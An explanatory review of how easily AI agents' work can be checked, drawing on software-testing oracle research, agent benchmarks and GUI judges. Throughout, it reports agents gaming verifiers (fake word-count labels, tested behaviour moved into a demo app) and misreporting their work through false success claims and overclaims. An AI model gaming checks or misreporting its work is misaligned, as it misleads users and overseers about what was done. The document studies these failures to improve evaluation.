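# How the verifiability of a domain affects AI agents' honesty and reward hacking

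## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, by running commands, editing files or clicking on a screen, and then tells a person what it did. A program can check some of this work, such as code that comes with tests or a change to a database. Other work, such as operating a desktop application, is much harder to check automatically. Verifiability is how easily and accurately anyone can decide whether the work is correct. An agent might misdescribe its work more often when nobody can easily check it. It might also learn to satisfy whatever check exists and neglect what the person wanted.

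### One task in two forms

In a hypothetical task, a user wants a drawing program to save a backup copy every five minutes instead of every thirty. In one form of the task, the program keeps this setting in a text file, and the agent changes the line `autosave_minutes = 30` to `autosave_minutes = 5`. A short script can then open the file and read the number. In the other form, the agent has to use the program's menus to open Preferences, find the right tab, type 5 into a box and press Apply. The box shows the 5 as soon as the agent types it, so a screenshot taken at that moment looks like success even if the agent never presses Apply.

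Either way, the agent ends by telling the user, "Autosave now runs every five minutes." This is the agent's final report, and it may be all the user reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who hand over long tasks rarely follow each action. The report then becomes the main account of what changed.

An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a result is correct, such as a test, a script or a person looking. The script that reads the settings file is a state check, an oracle that reads the final state of the environment and ignores what the agent says about it. The menu form might need an LLM judge, a language model that gives a verdict after looking at the screenshots or the report. Settings files belong to a well-instrumented domain, one where programs can read the state that matters. Programs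 can often read less in a native GUI, the graphical interface of a desktop or mobile application. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes that a graphical interface also gives the agent only visual confirmation, which is less certain than the exit code, a number signaling success or failure, that a command line returns.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes a close real parallel to the menu form. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to set a display's brightness to maximum. It opened the notification panel, swiped across the region where the slider would appear, noted that the swipe should have worked, and stopped without any evidence that anything had changed.

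A task that is easy to check can still be hard to do. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks, using either the screen or the command line, with the same goals, starting states and final-state checks. The best screen agent fully passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%, largely because the available commands did not cover everything the tasks required. So any difference in honesty between the two forms need not match the difference in success.

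The meaning of "the agent" also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats four things as one unit: the model, the software around it that supplies tools and memory (the harness), the environment, and the user who delegates the task. Moving the autosave task from a file to a menu changes much of this unit but not the model.

### Gaming the check and misreporting the work

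Oracles shape an agent before anyone uses it, because developers train agents by reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. A cleaning robot might earn points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and lose points for breaking it, and over many attempts it shifts towards whatever earned points. An oracle that assigns these points, or that scores an evaluation, is a verifier. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment. The points depend on the verifier's verdict, even when it differs from what the developers wanted, so a robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets.

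That is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check while defeating the purpose of the task. Misreporting is giving a false or unsupported account of one's work. The two often occur together, but an agent can do either alone. Suppose the script in the autosave task only searches the file for the text `autosave_minutes = 5`. An agent could add that text as a comment, which the drawing program ignores, and tell the user it had done so. This agent has gamed the check but reported honestly. Another agent, working without a check, could type a 5 into the Preferences box, forget to press Apply and tell the user that autosave has changed. This agent has misreported its work but has not reward hacked, because there was no check to game.

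In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) formally define the most common kind of misreport, false success. Let E be 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as the user required, and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. A false success is a run with E = 0 and R = 1. An honest failure has E = 0 and R = 0, and they count it as faithful, just like a real success. An agent that could not open a required file and used a substitute is also faithful if its report clearly discloses the switch.

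Misreporting includes more than false claims of success. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent can complete a task and still describe its work inaccurately, as when it changes the autosave setting correctly but falsely adds that it restarted the program to test the change. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such overclaims, which conflict with the agent's own tool records that it already has available, from ordinary hallucinations, which conflict with the input or with facts about the world.

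OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that separates gaming from misreporting in training. A model gives its answer and then a second output, a "confession", which earns reward only for honesty. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that counted badly, so the model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. It admitted the failure in its confessions, which grew more accurate as the gaming increased.

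*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might both hack and admit it. If an honest solution to a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling them, hacking earns more reward on average. Admitting the hack afterwards is easy to do and easy to verify, and the model keeps the first reward. The example is not perfectly clean, because a "(12)" after a sentence of some other length is already a false statement to the user, and the truth came out only in a channel built to ask for it.

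### Who holds the oracle

A check helps only those who can run it. Four parties might have access to an oracle: the agent while it works, the trainer who sets the reward, the evaluator who scores the agent, and the user who receives the report. The same domain can be easy for one of them to check and hard for another.

Work in desktop software can be much easier for the evaluator to verify than for the agent. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications. The agent sees screenshots and acts through the interface. Once it stops, the evaluator's scripts query databases, saved files and the applications' internal interfaces for facts that no screenshot shows.

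An agent can also create its own oracle and be misled by it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares an agent's score on tests it wrote or maintains with its score on a hidden evaluation. The score on the agent's own tests can stay high while the score on the hidden evaluation is low or falling.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluator reliable either. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that can inspect the desktop environment. When grading a task that asked for an image to be mirrored, the judge found the flip in the editing history and gave full marks, although nobody had saved the flipped image.

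Wei points out that checking becomes much easier once somebody has written tests or an answer key. A trainer can spread the effort of writing them over a great many attempts at the same task. A user with a one-off request usually can't, so work that was verifiable in training may be close to unverifiable in use.

For some users, the menu form of the autosave task is the easier one to check. A user who has never seen a configuration file will learn nothing from a script that reads one, but can open Preferences and look. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a suggestive result from simulated customer service. False success made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could independently verify the state of things, compared with nearly half in airline and retail tasks. Telecom differs from airlines in other ways too, and Advani wants more settings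 of this kind before concluding that the user's check caused the difference.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The main hypothesis is that weak oracles produce more misreporting, for two possible reasons. First, an agent that cannot check its own work is less likely to notice when it has failed. Second, if trainers cannot check the work, they have to reward whatever looks complete, which teaches the agent to make its work look complete.

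The second route has its fullest statement in an essay from an AI safety organisation, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Its author found that agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that a program cannot easily check. The essay puts this down mainly to poor incentives in how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. This is one heavy user's experience, chiefly with two Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. The troublesome tasks were also larger, harder and further from ordinary software engineering, so any of those features might be doing the work. (On difficulty, Advani found the opposite pattern: more false success on easier tasks.)

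A rival hypothesis is that strong, visible oracles provoke more gaming, so good instrumentation changes the kind of failure without removing it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. Agents without access to the 222 tests delivered real but unfinished libraries. Agents with access mostly scored near perfect, but in seven of twelve runs they put at least part of the tested behaviour in a demonstration app instead of the library. Ma and colleagues decline to call this reward hacking, since a correct library would have passed every test, but it qualifies under the broader definition above. One agent also misreported its work, describing its components as implemented when no library existed.

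This rival hypothesis is compatible with the main one because the two concern different failures. But it needs qualifying, because a check can be easy to run, exact and repeatable and still measure something other than the goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, makes this point and rates the gap between check and goal as low to medium for code with tests and high for search behaviour, even though a program can score both.

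The domain may matter less than the model and its training. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models file-review tasks and looked at the runs in which the agent had left files unread. Although the kind of work was the same, the share of these runs in which the agent explicitly claimed a complete review ranged from about 10% for one model to about 74% for another. The range narrows to between 59% and 96% if failing to mention the unread files also counts as misleading. Many of the models ran in their makers' own harnesses, so that software may account for some of the spread.

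The remaining rival explanation is error, since much misreporting may come from agents that wrongly believe they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, finds that some report success after making no progress. It attributes this either to real misjudgment or to a habit of using the report to exit, and observers cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone. OpenAI found that when its model failed to confess, the usual reason was confusion. In *RUIBench* (2026), which covers robot control, a fresh judge saw only the final camera frames that the agents had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of one agent's false claims and 80.9% of another's. This complicates the error explanation, because the agents had the evidence but mostly made their claims without another look.

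Plain error and the main hypothesis can predict the same result, because mistakes survive longer where checks are weak. Giving the agent a good check and making it read the result would help separate the two. False claims caused by error should then mostly disappear, but some should remain if training has given the agent a habit of sounding as if the work is finished. Ma and colleagues came close to the right design. They held the task and model fixed and varied only the agent's access to the tests and the accompanying instructions. But they used a single coding task, and they measured test scores and the state of the library, not how often the agent's reports were false. Zhou and colleagues matched tasks across two interfaces, but they scored the final state of the software rather than whether the reports were true. The answer therefore has to come from partial comparisons.

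### Honesty without a claim about intent

In everyday speech, being dishonest means saying something you believe is false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. In its example, an agent runs tests, the log records a failure, and the agent reports that all tests passed. The paper counts the report as dishonest if the agent's reasoning just before it shows that the agent judged the tests to have failed. Without such evidence, the report is still wrong, but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". Few comparisons between domains could meet this standard, because companies often withhold a model's original reasoning, and even that reasoning may be incomplete.

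In what follows, an agent's report is therefore honest if it matches what the record of the work supports. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in this way, without inferring intent, and Xu and colleagues use the term "mismatch" for the same reason. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The drawback is that this definition doesn't separate lies from innocent mistakes, so users can judge from the rate of misreporting how far to rely on an agent's word, but not why the agent misreported.

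## How software testers build oracles and measure their strength

To decide whether an agent's report matches its work, someone first has to decide whether the work is correct. Software testers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. A tester can easily generate a million inputs for a program, but learns little from running them without an oracle, which is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) survey attempts to solve this problem. They found that methods for generating inputs had advanced a long way, but methods for checking outputs lagged behind and held back automated testing as a whole.

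### The oracle problem

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 survey quoted by the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking whether a test's output is correct. It could be a table, a hand calculation, a simulated result or an informal description of the design.

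All of these assume that somebody can work out the right answer. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable programs" dealt with cases where nobody can, because people wrote the program to find that answer. Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. In an example from DevelopSense, a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine has a fault, because no cosine is greater than 1.

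A check like this can reject an output but can't confirm that it is correct. DevelopSense argues that the same is true of every oracle, so a passing test means only that one check found no problem. For example, a calculator that displays the answer to 2 + 2 as a white 4 on a white background would pass any test of its arithmetic, even though users couldn't see the answer. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

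Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four classes. The largest class, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which compare a program with a formal statement of what it should do. A specification for a stack of items might require that adding an item and then removing it leave the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. Such statements are precise, but few programs have them, and they go out of date quickly.

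Derived oracles (245 publications) take the expected behavior from another source, such as the program's documentation, an earlier version of the program or a second program. Implicit oracles (76) rely on general knowledge that applies to nearly all software, for example that a crash is almost always an error. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

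People are expensive to use as oracles, and they make mistakes. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which a tool monitored running Java programs and inferred rules that the programs seemed to follow. People who then had to separate the correct rules from the incorrect ones misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

An oracle can make two kinds of error. The wrong-pass rate, a, is the share of incorrect results that it accepts. The wrong-fail rate, b, is the share of correct results that it rejects. The term "false positive" is ambiguous here, because testers usually use it for a wrong fail and machine-learning authors for a wrong pass. Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with an imaginary one that is always right. They call the oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct (a = 0), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (b = 0).

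*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a simple example of a test wrongly failing a program. The test expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects the program's output of 1.3334, even though that is accurate enough for the program's users. The paper adds that oracles are rarely sound in practice, mostly because they check only part of what a program does.

### Checking without a known answer

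Differential testing runs two programs that should do the same job on the same input and compares their outputs. It needs no expected answer, only a second program, ideally written by a different team or in a different programming language. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three or more versions, a tester can go with the majority output. Programs may also agree because they contain the same mistake, which is a particular worry if one agent writes both versions, since it may misread the task in the same way twice.

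Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester finds a relation that must hold between the outputs for different inputs. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function, for which eˣ times e⁻ˣ is always 1. For x = 0.3 and x = −0.3, a correct program returns about 1.3499 and 0.7408, whose product is about 1. A faulty program that used the approximation 1 + x would return 1.3 and 0.7, whose product is 0.91, so the test would catch the fault without anyone knowing the true value of e⁰·³.

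But a metamorphic relation can't detect a fault that preserves it. If the program doubles x before it starts, for example, it returns 1.8221 and 0.5488. Their product is still 1, to within rounding, so the test passes even though both answers are badly wrong. A program that returned 1 for every input would pass too.

*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) shows the same weakness in a program that computes a Fourier transform, which converts a signal into its component frequencies. The program has one wrong number in its formula, so for the input (1, 0, 1, 0) it returns (2, 1, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 2, 0). One known relation is that adding 1 to the first input value adds 1 to every output value. For (2, 0, 1, 0), the faulty program returns (3, 2, 1, 1), which satisfies the relation. The relation misses the fault because the wrong number is in a factor that equals 1 for the first input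 value, whatever the number is.

Two other checks did catch it. One compared the program with a second implementation. The other applied the inverse transform to the output and did not recover the original signal. Yu and Guo propose such round trips as a standalone method. A round trip can also miss errors, because matching mistakes in the two programs can cancel out.

Regression testing uses the previous version of a program as the oracle for the next one. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (Tiwari, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that records the inputs and outputs of selected parts of a program in real use, then writes tests to check that later versions return the same outputs. The tool produced 14,222 tests from three open-source Java projects, of which 13,878 passed. The other 344 failed on the same version that had supplied their expected results, so the oracle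 rejected some behaviour it should have accepted.

The larger problem is that the old version may be wrong. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, describe a "Regression Only Trap". If a generated test must pass on the current code to be accepted, it can't catch a bug already in that code. Worse, a test that has recorded a bug as the expected behaviour will fail when somebody fixes the bug. Harman and colleagues, writing from experience at Meta, want test generators to look for faults in each new change just before it goes live, which they consider a harder problem.

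Crash detection is the easiest oracle to build. A tester can feed a program random inputs, a practice known as fuzzing, and wait for it to crash or freeze. The tester doesn't need to know what the program is for, so companies can use the method on a huge scale. Meta's automatic testing tool Sapienz started out with crash detection in 2017. The method misses every wrong answer from a program that keeps running. It can also reject correct behaviour, because a few programs, such as those that look for crashes in other software, are supposed to crash.

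### What an oracle can read

An oracle can check only what it can observe, and Staats and colleagues show why this matters with a program of a few lines. In each round, the program takes in a number and should output the number it received in the previous round, but it mistakenly doubles each number when storing it. After one round, the stored number is already wrong, but an oracle that checks only the output would miss the fault because the output is still the starting value of 0, which is correct.

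If a tester tries all 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50, for one round each, an oracle that reads only the output cannot catch the fault, while one that also reads the stored number is certain to catch it. If the tester runs a single random test of two rounds, the doubled number has time to reach the output, so the chance of detection is 99% with the output alone and 99.99% with the stored number as well. Better tests can therefore make up for an oracle that reads less of the program's state, at least when the hidden error eventually reaches the output.

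The autosave task is similar. The script reads the stored setting directly, while a person has to close and reopen Preferences to see whether the 5 was saved. Neither check would detect whether the agent had also erased the user's list of recent files.

### Measuring strength with planted faults

Testers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But a test can run code without checking what it does. Tiwari and colleagues describe a function in PDFBox, a PDF library, that looks up a font's name. Seven existing tests ran this function, and all seven still passed when its entire contents were replaced with an instruction to return nothing, or to return the letter A.

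Swapping out the code in this way is an extreme form of mutation testing. In mutation testing, the tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and counts how many of these "mutants" the tests catch. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) was among the first studies of the method. It describes the usual goal of testing as finding a limited set of inputs such that, pathological cases aside, a program that handles those inputs correctly will handle all inputs correctly. Mutation testing has the more modest goal of checking whether the tests would catch certain specific faults.

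Suppose a tester makes ten faulty copies of a working billing program. Four crash, five run normally but charge the wrong amount, and one charges the right amount but prints the wrong date on the bill. The tester writes a full set of assertions, which are statements in a test that compare each amount with the expected one. These tests catch nine of the ten copies, because a crash also makes them fail. Crash detection alone catches four. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the difference between 90% and 40% comes entirely from the oracle. If an agent's incorrect work resembled these ten copies, the wrong-pass rate would be a = 0.1 with the assertions and a = 0.6 with crash detection alone.

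Staats and colleagues argue that a mutation score always measures the tests and the oracle together. Researchers had distinguished "strong" mutation testing, where a mutant counts as caught only if its output changes, from "weak" mutation testing, where a change in the program's internal state is enough. Staats and colleagues treat these as the same method with different oracles. With a powerful oracle, a few simple tests can be enough, but an oracle that checks only outputs needs tests that make each fault change the output.

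A score based on only ten mutants is imprecise, because catching nine of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and counting them understates how strong the tests are. Harman and colleagues avoid this problem at Meta by keeping a generated test only if it catches a mutant that every existing test misses.

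A bigger difficulty for judging agents is that planted faults are usually small slips, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, whereas an agent may misunderstand the request and carry out the wrong task flawlessly. A high mutation score is weak evidence that the tests would catch that. It also doesn't measure b, which requires running the oracle on work already known to be correct, preferably including solutions the test's author didn't anticipate.

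### How far to trust work that has passed

The probability that work is correct once it has passed a check depends on the two error rates and on p, the share of the agent's work that is correct before anyone checks it.

Of all the work the agent produces, a share p is correct, and the oracle accepts 1 − b of that, which makes p(1 − b). A share 1 − p is incorrect, and the oracle accepts a of that, which makes (1 − p)a. The chance that accepted work is correct is the first amount divided by the total that the oracle accepts:

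p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose an agent gets a hard kind of task right 20% of the time, and an oracle rejects 5% of correct work. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 190 of those pass. If the oracle accepts 1% of incorrect work (a = 0.01), 8 of the 800 incorrect attempts also pass, so 96% of accepted work is correct (190 out of 198). If a = 0.30, the oracle still rejects 70% of incorrect work, but 240 incorrect attempts pass and only 44% of accepted work is correct (190 out of 430).

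In the billing example, if p and b stay the same, 70% of accepted work would be correct with full assertions and 28% with crash detection alone.

A weak oracle does much less damage when the agent is good at the task. With p = 0.8, accepted work is correct 93% of the time even at a = 0.30. So the same tests can be adequate for routine jobs and nearly useless for jobs at the edge of an agent's ability, which are often the ones users most want checked.

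Retrying until the check passes makes the user more likely to end up with wrong work. At p = 0.2 and a = 0.30, an agent that makes one attempt per task delivers wrong work that passes the check in 24% of tasks, and in another 57% the user learns that the check failed. If the agent instead makes independent attempts until one passes, it can truthfully report "all tests pass" on every task, but the work is wrong in about 56% of them.

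The formula also treats a as fixed. If training pushes an agent towards the mistakes that a check accepts, more of its incorrect work will pass than one would expect from the mutation score.

### Oracles that agents write for themselves

Coding agents now commonly write tests along with code, so the strength of the oracle depends partly on the agent. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) measured the strength of these tests using 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five agents across 2,807 public software projects. A program searched the lines that the agents had added to test files and sorted the 86,156 sets of changes by the kind of assertion it found.

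A file counted as strong if it compared a result with an expected value, checked for a particular error, type or content, or combined such checks. It counted as weak if it had no assertions, or only checks such as whether a result existed or one function had called another. By this standard, 80.2% of the changes were weak. That figure probably understates the tests' quality, since an agent may have added a few lines to a file that already had good assertions. New test files are better evidence because the agent wrote everything in them. Among these, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

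A test without assertions still fails if the code crashes. Many of the weak files therefore had some use, but they could detect only crashes. That oracle caught four of the ten billing faults. A reviewer who sees only that a change includes tests can't distinguish these files from ones that would have caught nine.

The strong files are not necessarily good either, because the program checked only whether an assertion compared two values, not whether they were the right ones. Banik and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that recorded what the code did instead of what it should have done. This is the same Regression Only Trap, but here the agent may have written the bug itself, minutes before writing the test.

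The percentages describe agents active between December 2024 and July 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The spread between agents may last longer than the percentages, and so may a smaller difference between types of task. Agents wrote strong oracles in about 25% of their test changes when fixing a bug or writing tests, and in 18% when adding a feature. Banik and colleagues take this as a reason to ask for verification explicitly.

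Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, followed a single agent through a much longer job. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system, together with the assembler, compiler and linker that turn its source code into a working program. Monperrus set the goals and wrote none of the code. The agent wrote its own oracles as well, and the full transcript shows how often it used the four that ran as scripts:

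| Oracle | What it checks | Runs | Failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolchain tests | Results of 16 small programs built with the agent's tools | 64 | 8 | 5 |
| Operating system test | Text that the running system prints in reply to typed commands | 51 | 15 | 4 |
| Game test | A full battle in a game that the agent wrote for the system | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed point | Whether the agent's tools, rebuilt with themselves, come out identical | 2 | 0 | 0 |

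Of the 125 runs, 23 failed. Most of the "no verdict" runs hung or crashed before reaching a result, and Monperrus advises treating these as failures.

The first three oracles in the table compare an output with an expected one. The agent also used differential testing while it still had human-written tools to compare against. For instance, it checked that its linker's output matched a standard tool's byte for byte. After it stopped using those tools, it relied on the fixed point instead. A human-written compiler built the first version of the agent's tools, the first version built a second from the same source code, and the second built a third. The second and third had to be identical. This check needs neither an expected answer nor a reference program, but a compiler that makes the same mistake every time can pass it. The operating system test could catch such mistakes because it ran a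 large program that the compiler had built.

Monperrus used other agents to go through the transcript and list every defect, and a script to check their quotations against it. The agents found 113 defects in the system, 45 of them silent, meaning they produced wrong behaviour but no error message. One silent defect made the system treat every typed "b" as a backspace, so the command "build" appeared as "uild". This gave the system's crash handlers nothing to catch, but the operating system test failed because it compared the text on the screen with the expected text.

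Another defect is a real case of two mistakes cancelling out. The compiler used the same wrong formula to find items in a list when storing them and when reading them back, so a test that did both passed. The defect showed up only when a program read a list that Linux had written.

Monperrus credits the oracles with making the project possible, and the agent probably would have missed some of these faults without them. But this was one session with one model, and nobody ran the same job with weaker oracles. The scripted oracles were the first to reveal only 25 of the 127 defects in the full list, which includes faults in the tests and the surroundings as well as in the system itself. Many others appeared when the build failed or when the agent reread its own code. The commit messages, in which the agent described its changes as it saved them, mention 59 of the system's 113 defects. The agent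 found and fixed the rest between saves, so someone relying on the messages would have learned of only about half the system's defects.

Twelve defects were in the oracles. The test runner skipped one program because the agent had never entered that program's expected result. Another script timed out waiting for a start-up message it could no longer receive, although the machine was working properly. The worst were improvised checks that printed a success message such as "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed. These misled the agent until it noticed an error directly above the success message and reran each step separately. If it had accepted the success message, it would have sent the user a false report supported by a line in its own log.

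## Checking work done through a graphical interface

Scripts could test the operating system that Monperrus's agent built because its results were text and files. A graphical interface produces pictures for people, so a checking program has to interpret the picture or check the result without it.

Software testers faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. *Automated Test Oracles for GUIs* (Memon, Pollack and Soffa, 2000) models an interface as a set of objects, such as windows, buttons and text boxes, each with properties such as its caption or whether it is greyed out. The tester writes down what each action requires and what it changes. From this, a checking program, the oracle, computes the state the interface should be in after each action and compares it with the state it reads from the running program. For the autosave task, the tester might write that closing Preferences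 without pressing Apply returns the box to 30.

Qing Xie and Memon later compared six such oracles on four programs in *Designing and Comparing Automated Test Oracles for GUI-Based Software Applications* (2007). The oracles differed in how much of the interface they checked and how often. Tests with weak oracles missed many more faults. A thorough check at the very end often found the most faults for the effort it took, but some faults were visible only briefly in the middle of a test.

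An agent's work is harder to check for two reasons. Memon's oracles read the properties of buttons and boxes from the program itself, while many judges of agents get only screenshots. Memon's testers also chose every click in advance, so they could specify the correct state at each step, whereas an agent picks its own route and several end states may satisfy the user.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

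Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an interface displays from the underlying state, such as file contents, settings and background processes, in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. They note that even people find it hard to judge from the screen whether some tasks have succeeded. Unsaved work, like the mirrored image in *Interactive Reward Agent*, is the simplest case, because it can look the same on the screen as saved work.

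The screen can also show less progress than the agent has made. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 long tasks that need both a graphical interface and a command line. In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 edited the contents of a Word document directly, then opened it in LibreOffice Writer to check the result. Writer displayed an old copy that it had kept in memory. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct file with an outdated one.

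A screenshot records a single moment, so a slow-loading window or a pop-up can change the verdict. Researchers often remove such cases before they measure anything. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dropped tasks with unstable screens, such as those with feedback pop-ups. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replayed each recorded run six times and kept it only if the outcome was always the same and the last three screenshots closely matched. This filtering makes comparisons between judges fair, but judges probably make more errors on everyday desktop work than the published rates suggest.

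Small details on the screen can also be hard to read. In a pinball task in *WeaveBench*, GPT-5.5 recorded a score of 182,470 when the game displayed 182,170, because a "1" in the game's blocky font looked like a "4". But such mistakes accounted for under 4% of the failures of three leading models. Information missing from the screenshot seems to matter more than how well a model can read it.

The judge has to interpret the user's request, because comparing the final screen with a reference picture isn't enough. Two correct results can differ in window position, colour theme or font, and a user who asks for a blue title will usually accept many shades of blue.

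Unwanted side effects are even harder to detect. The screen mostly shows the window in front, so it could look the same whether an agent only changed the right setting or also deleted a folder. To catch such side effects, a checker needs a record of the system's state before the task and a rule for which changes the task allows.

### What a checker can read on the web, on a phone and on a desktop

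A web browser holds each page as a tree of elements with text and attributes, known as the document object model. A program can query this tree and read the page's address without analyzing pixels. But the tree is only the browser's copy. Whether a shop has recorded an order depends on a database on the shop's server, which customers can't read. Evaluators host their own copies of the websites so that they can read the databases directly.

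Mobile applications usually provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of the items on the screen that screen readers use to describe them to blind users. It can include an item's name, its type and whether it is switched on. Phones normally keep each application's files private from other applications, so a checker without special privileges can access little more than the user can. Cui and colleagues gave their checker no command line on Android, so it could only use screenshots and taps. Evaluators who control a simulated phone can check more, and the mobile benchmark AndroidWorld has a hand-written checking script for every task.

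Native desktop applications vary most in how much access they give to their state. They may offer an accessibility tree too, and any program the user runs can usually open the user's files. But each application stores its state in its own way, and some changes exist only in memory until somebody saves them. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 16 desktop applications a set of commands that agents could use alongside the screen. The 45 commands for the 3D-modelling program Blender can inspect or alter almost any part of a scene, while the 10 for the email program Thunderbird mostly open a window or start a new message.

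The label "desktop" is a poor guide to how verifiable a task is. For example, a drawing program that writes its settings to a text file is easier to check than a website whose database the checker can't access.

### Judges that only look

The least access a judge can have is a screenshot of the finished work. Cui and colleagues compared this with richer kinds of evidence on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real Linux desktop. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that newer ones have since replaced, attempted 361 tasks. Several judges, all built on that same model, then scored the runs. Human review put the number of real successes at about 236, which makes it possible to work out both error rates from the published results:

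| What the judge sees or does | Wrong-pass rate (a) | Wrong-fail rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the final screenshot | 23% | 27% |
| Sees the final screenshot and all actions, and checks each sub-goal | 12% | 23% |
| Sees the last 15 screenshots, all actions and the agent's own text | 24% | 11% |
| Plans checks that a second agent carries out in the interface | 19% | 9% |
| Reviews chosen screenshots, runs commands and operates the interface itself | 11% | 5% |

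Judges that only look at the screenshots they are given seem to trade wrong passes for wrong rejections. Checking each sub-goal roughly halved the wrong passes, but the judge still rejected almost a quarter of correct work. With more screenshots, the judge accepted much of that correct work but passed as many failures as before. Only the judge in the last row, which could look for missing evidence, had low rates of both errors.

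A judge may also read what the agent wrote about its own work, but a misleading report could then help a failed task pass. When Cui and colleagues added the agent's actions and text to a set of screenshots, the judge's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.7% for the Claude agent but fell from 86.7% to 85.3% for a much weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning. Each difference amounts to only about five runs, so this is weak evidence at most. Designers of judges still guard against the risk. Cui and colleagues use a separate model to strip the agent's plans and interpretations from the record, leaving what it saw and did. The VeriCUA judge is instructed not to treat labels such as "Done" or "saved" as evidence by themselves.

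### Reading the structure behind the screen

An accessibility tree gives a judge exact text and values in place of pixels. *AJ-Bench* tests how much this helps, using 104 recorded runs of office tasks involving slides, text documents and spreadsheets. People checked every label. Judges are graded by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted runs that are correct with the share of correct runs that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 100.

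Shi and colleagues first gave the judges only the record of each run. They then restored the final state of the desktop and let the judges inspect it with tools:

| Judge | Access | Slides | Documents | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Record only | 45 | 48 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | Live desktop | 76 | 72 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Record only | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Live desktop | 83 | 79 | 80 |

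Access raised the scores by between 9 and 31 points. For comparison, if half the runs were successes, a judge that accepted everything would score 67. Increasing the reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini generally judged better with medium effort than with low, but high effort brought no consistent further gain.

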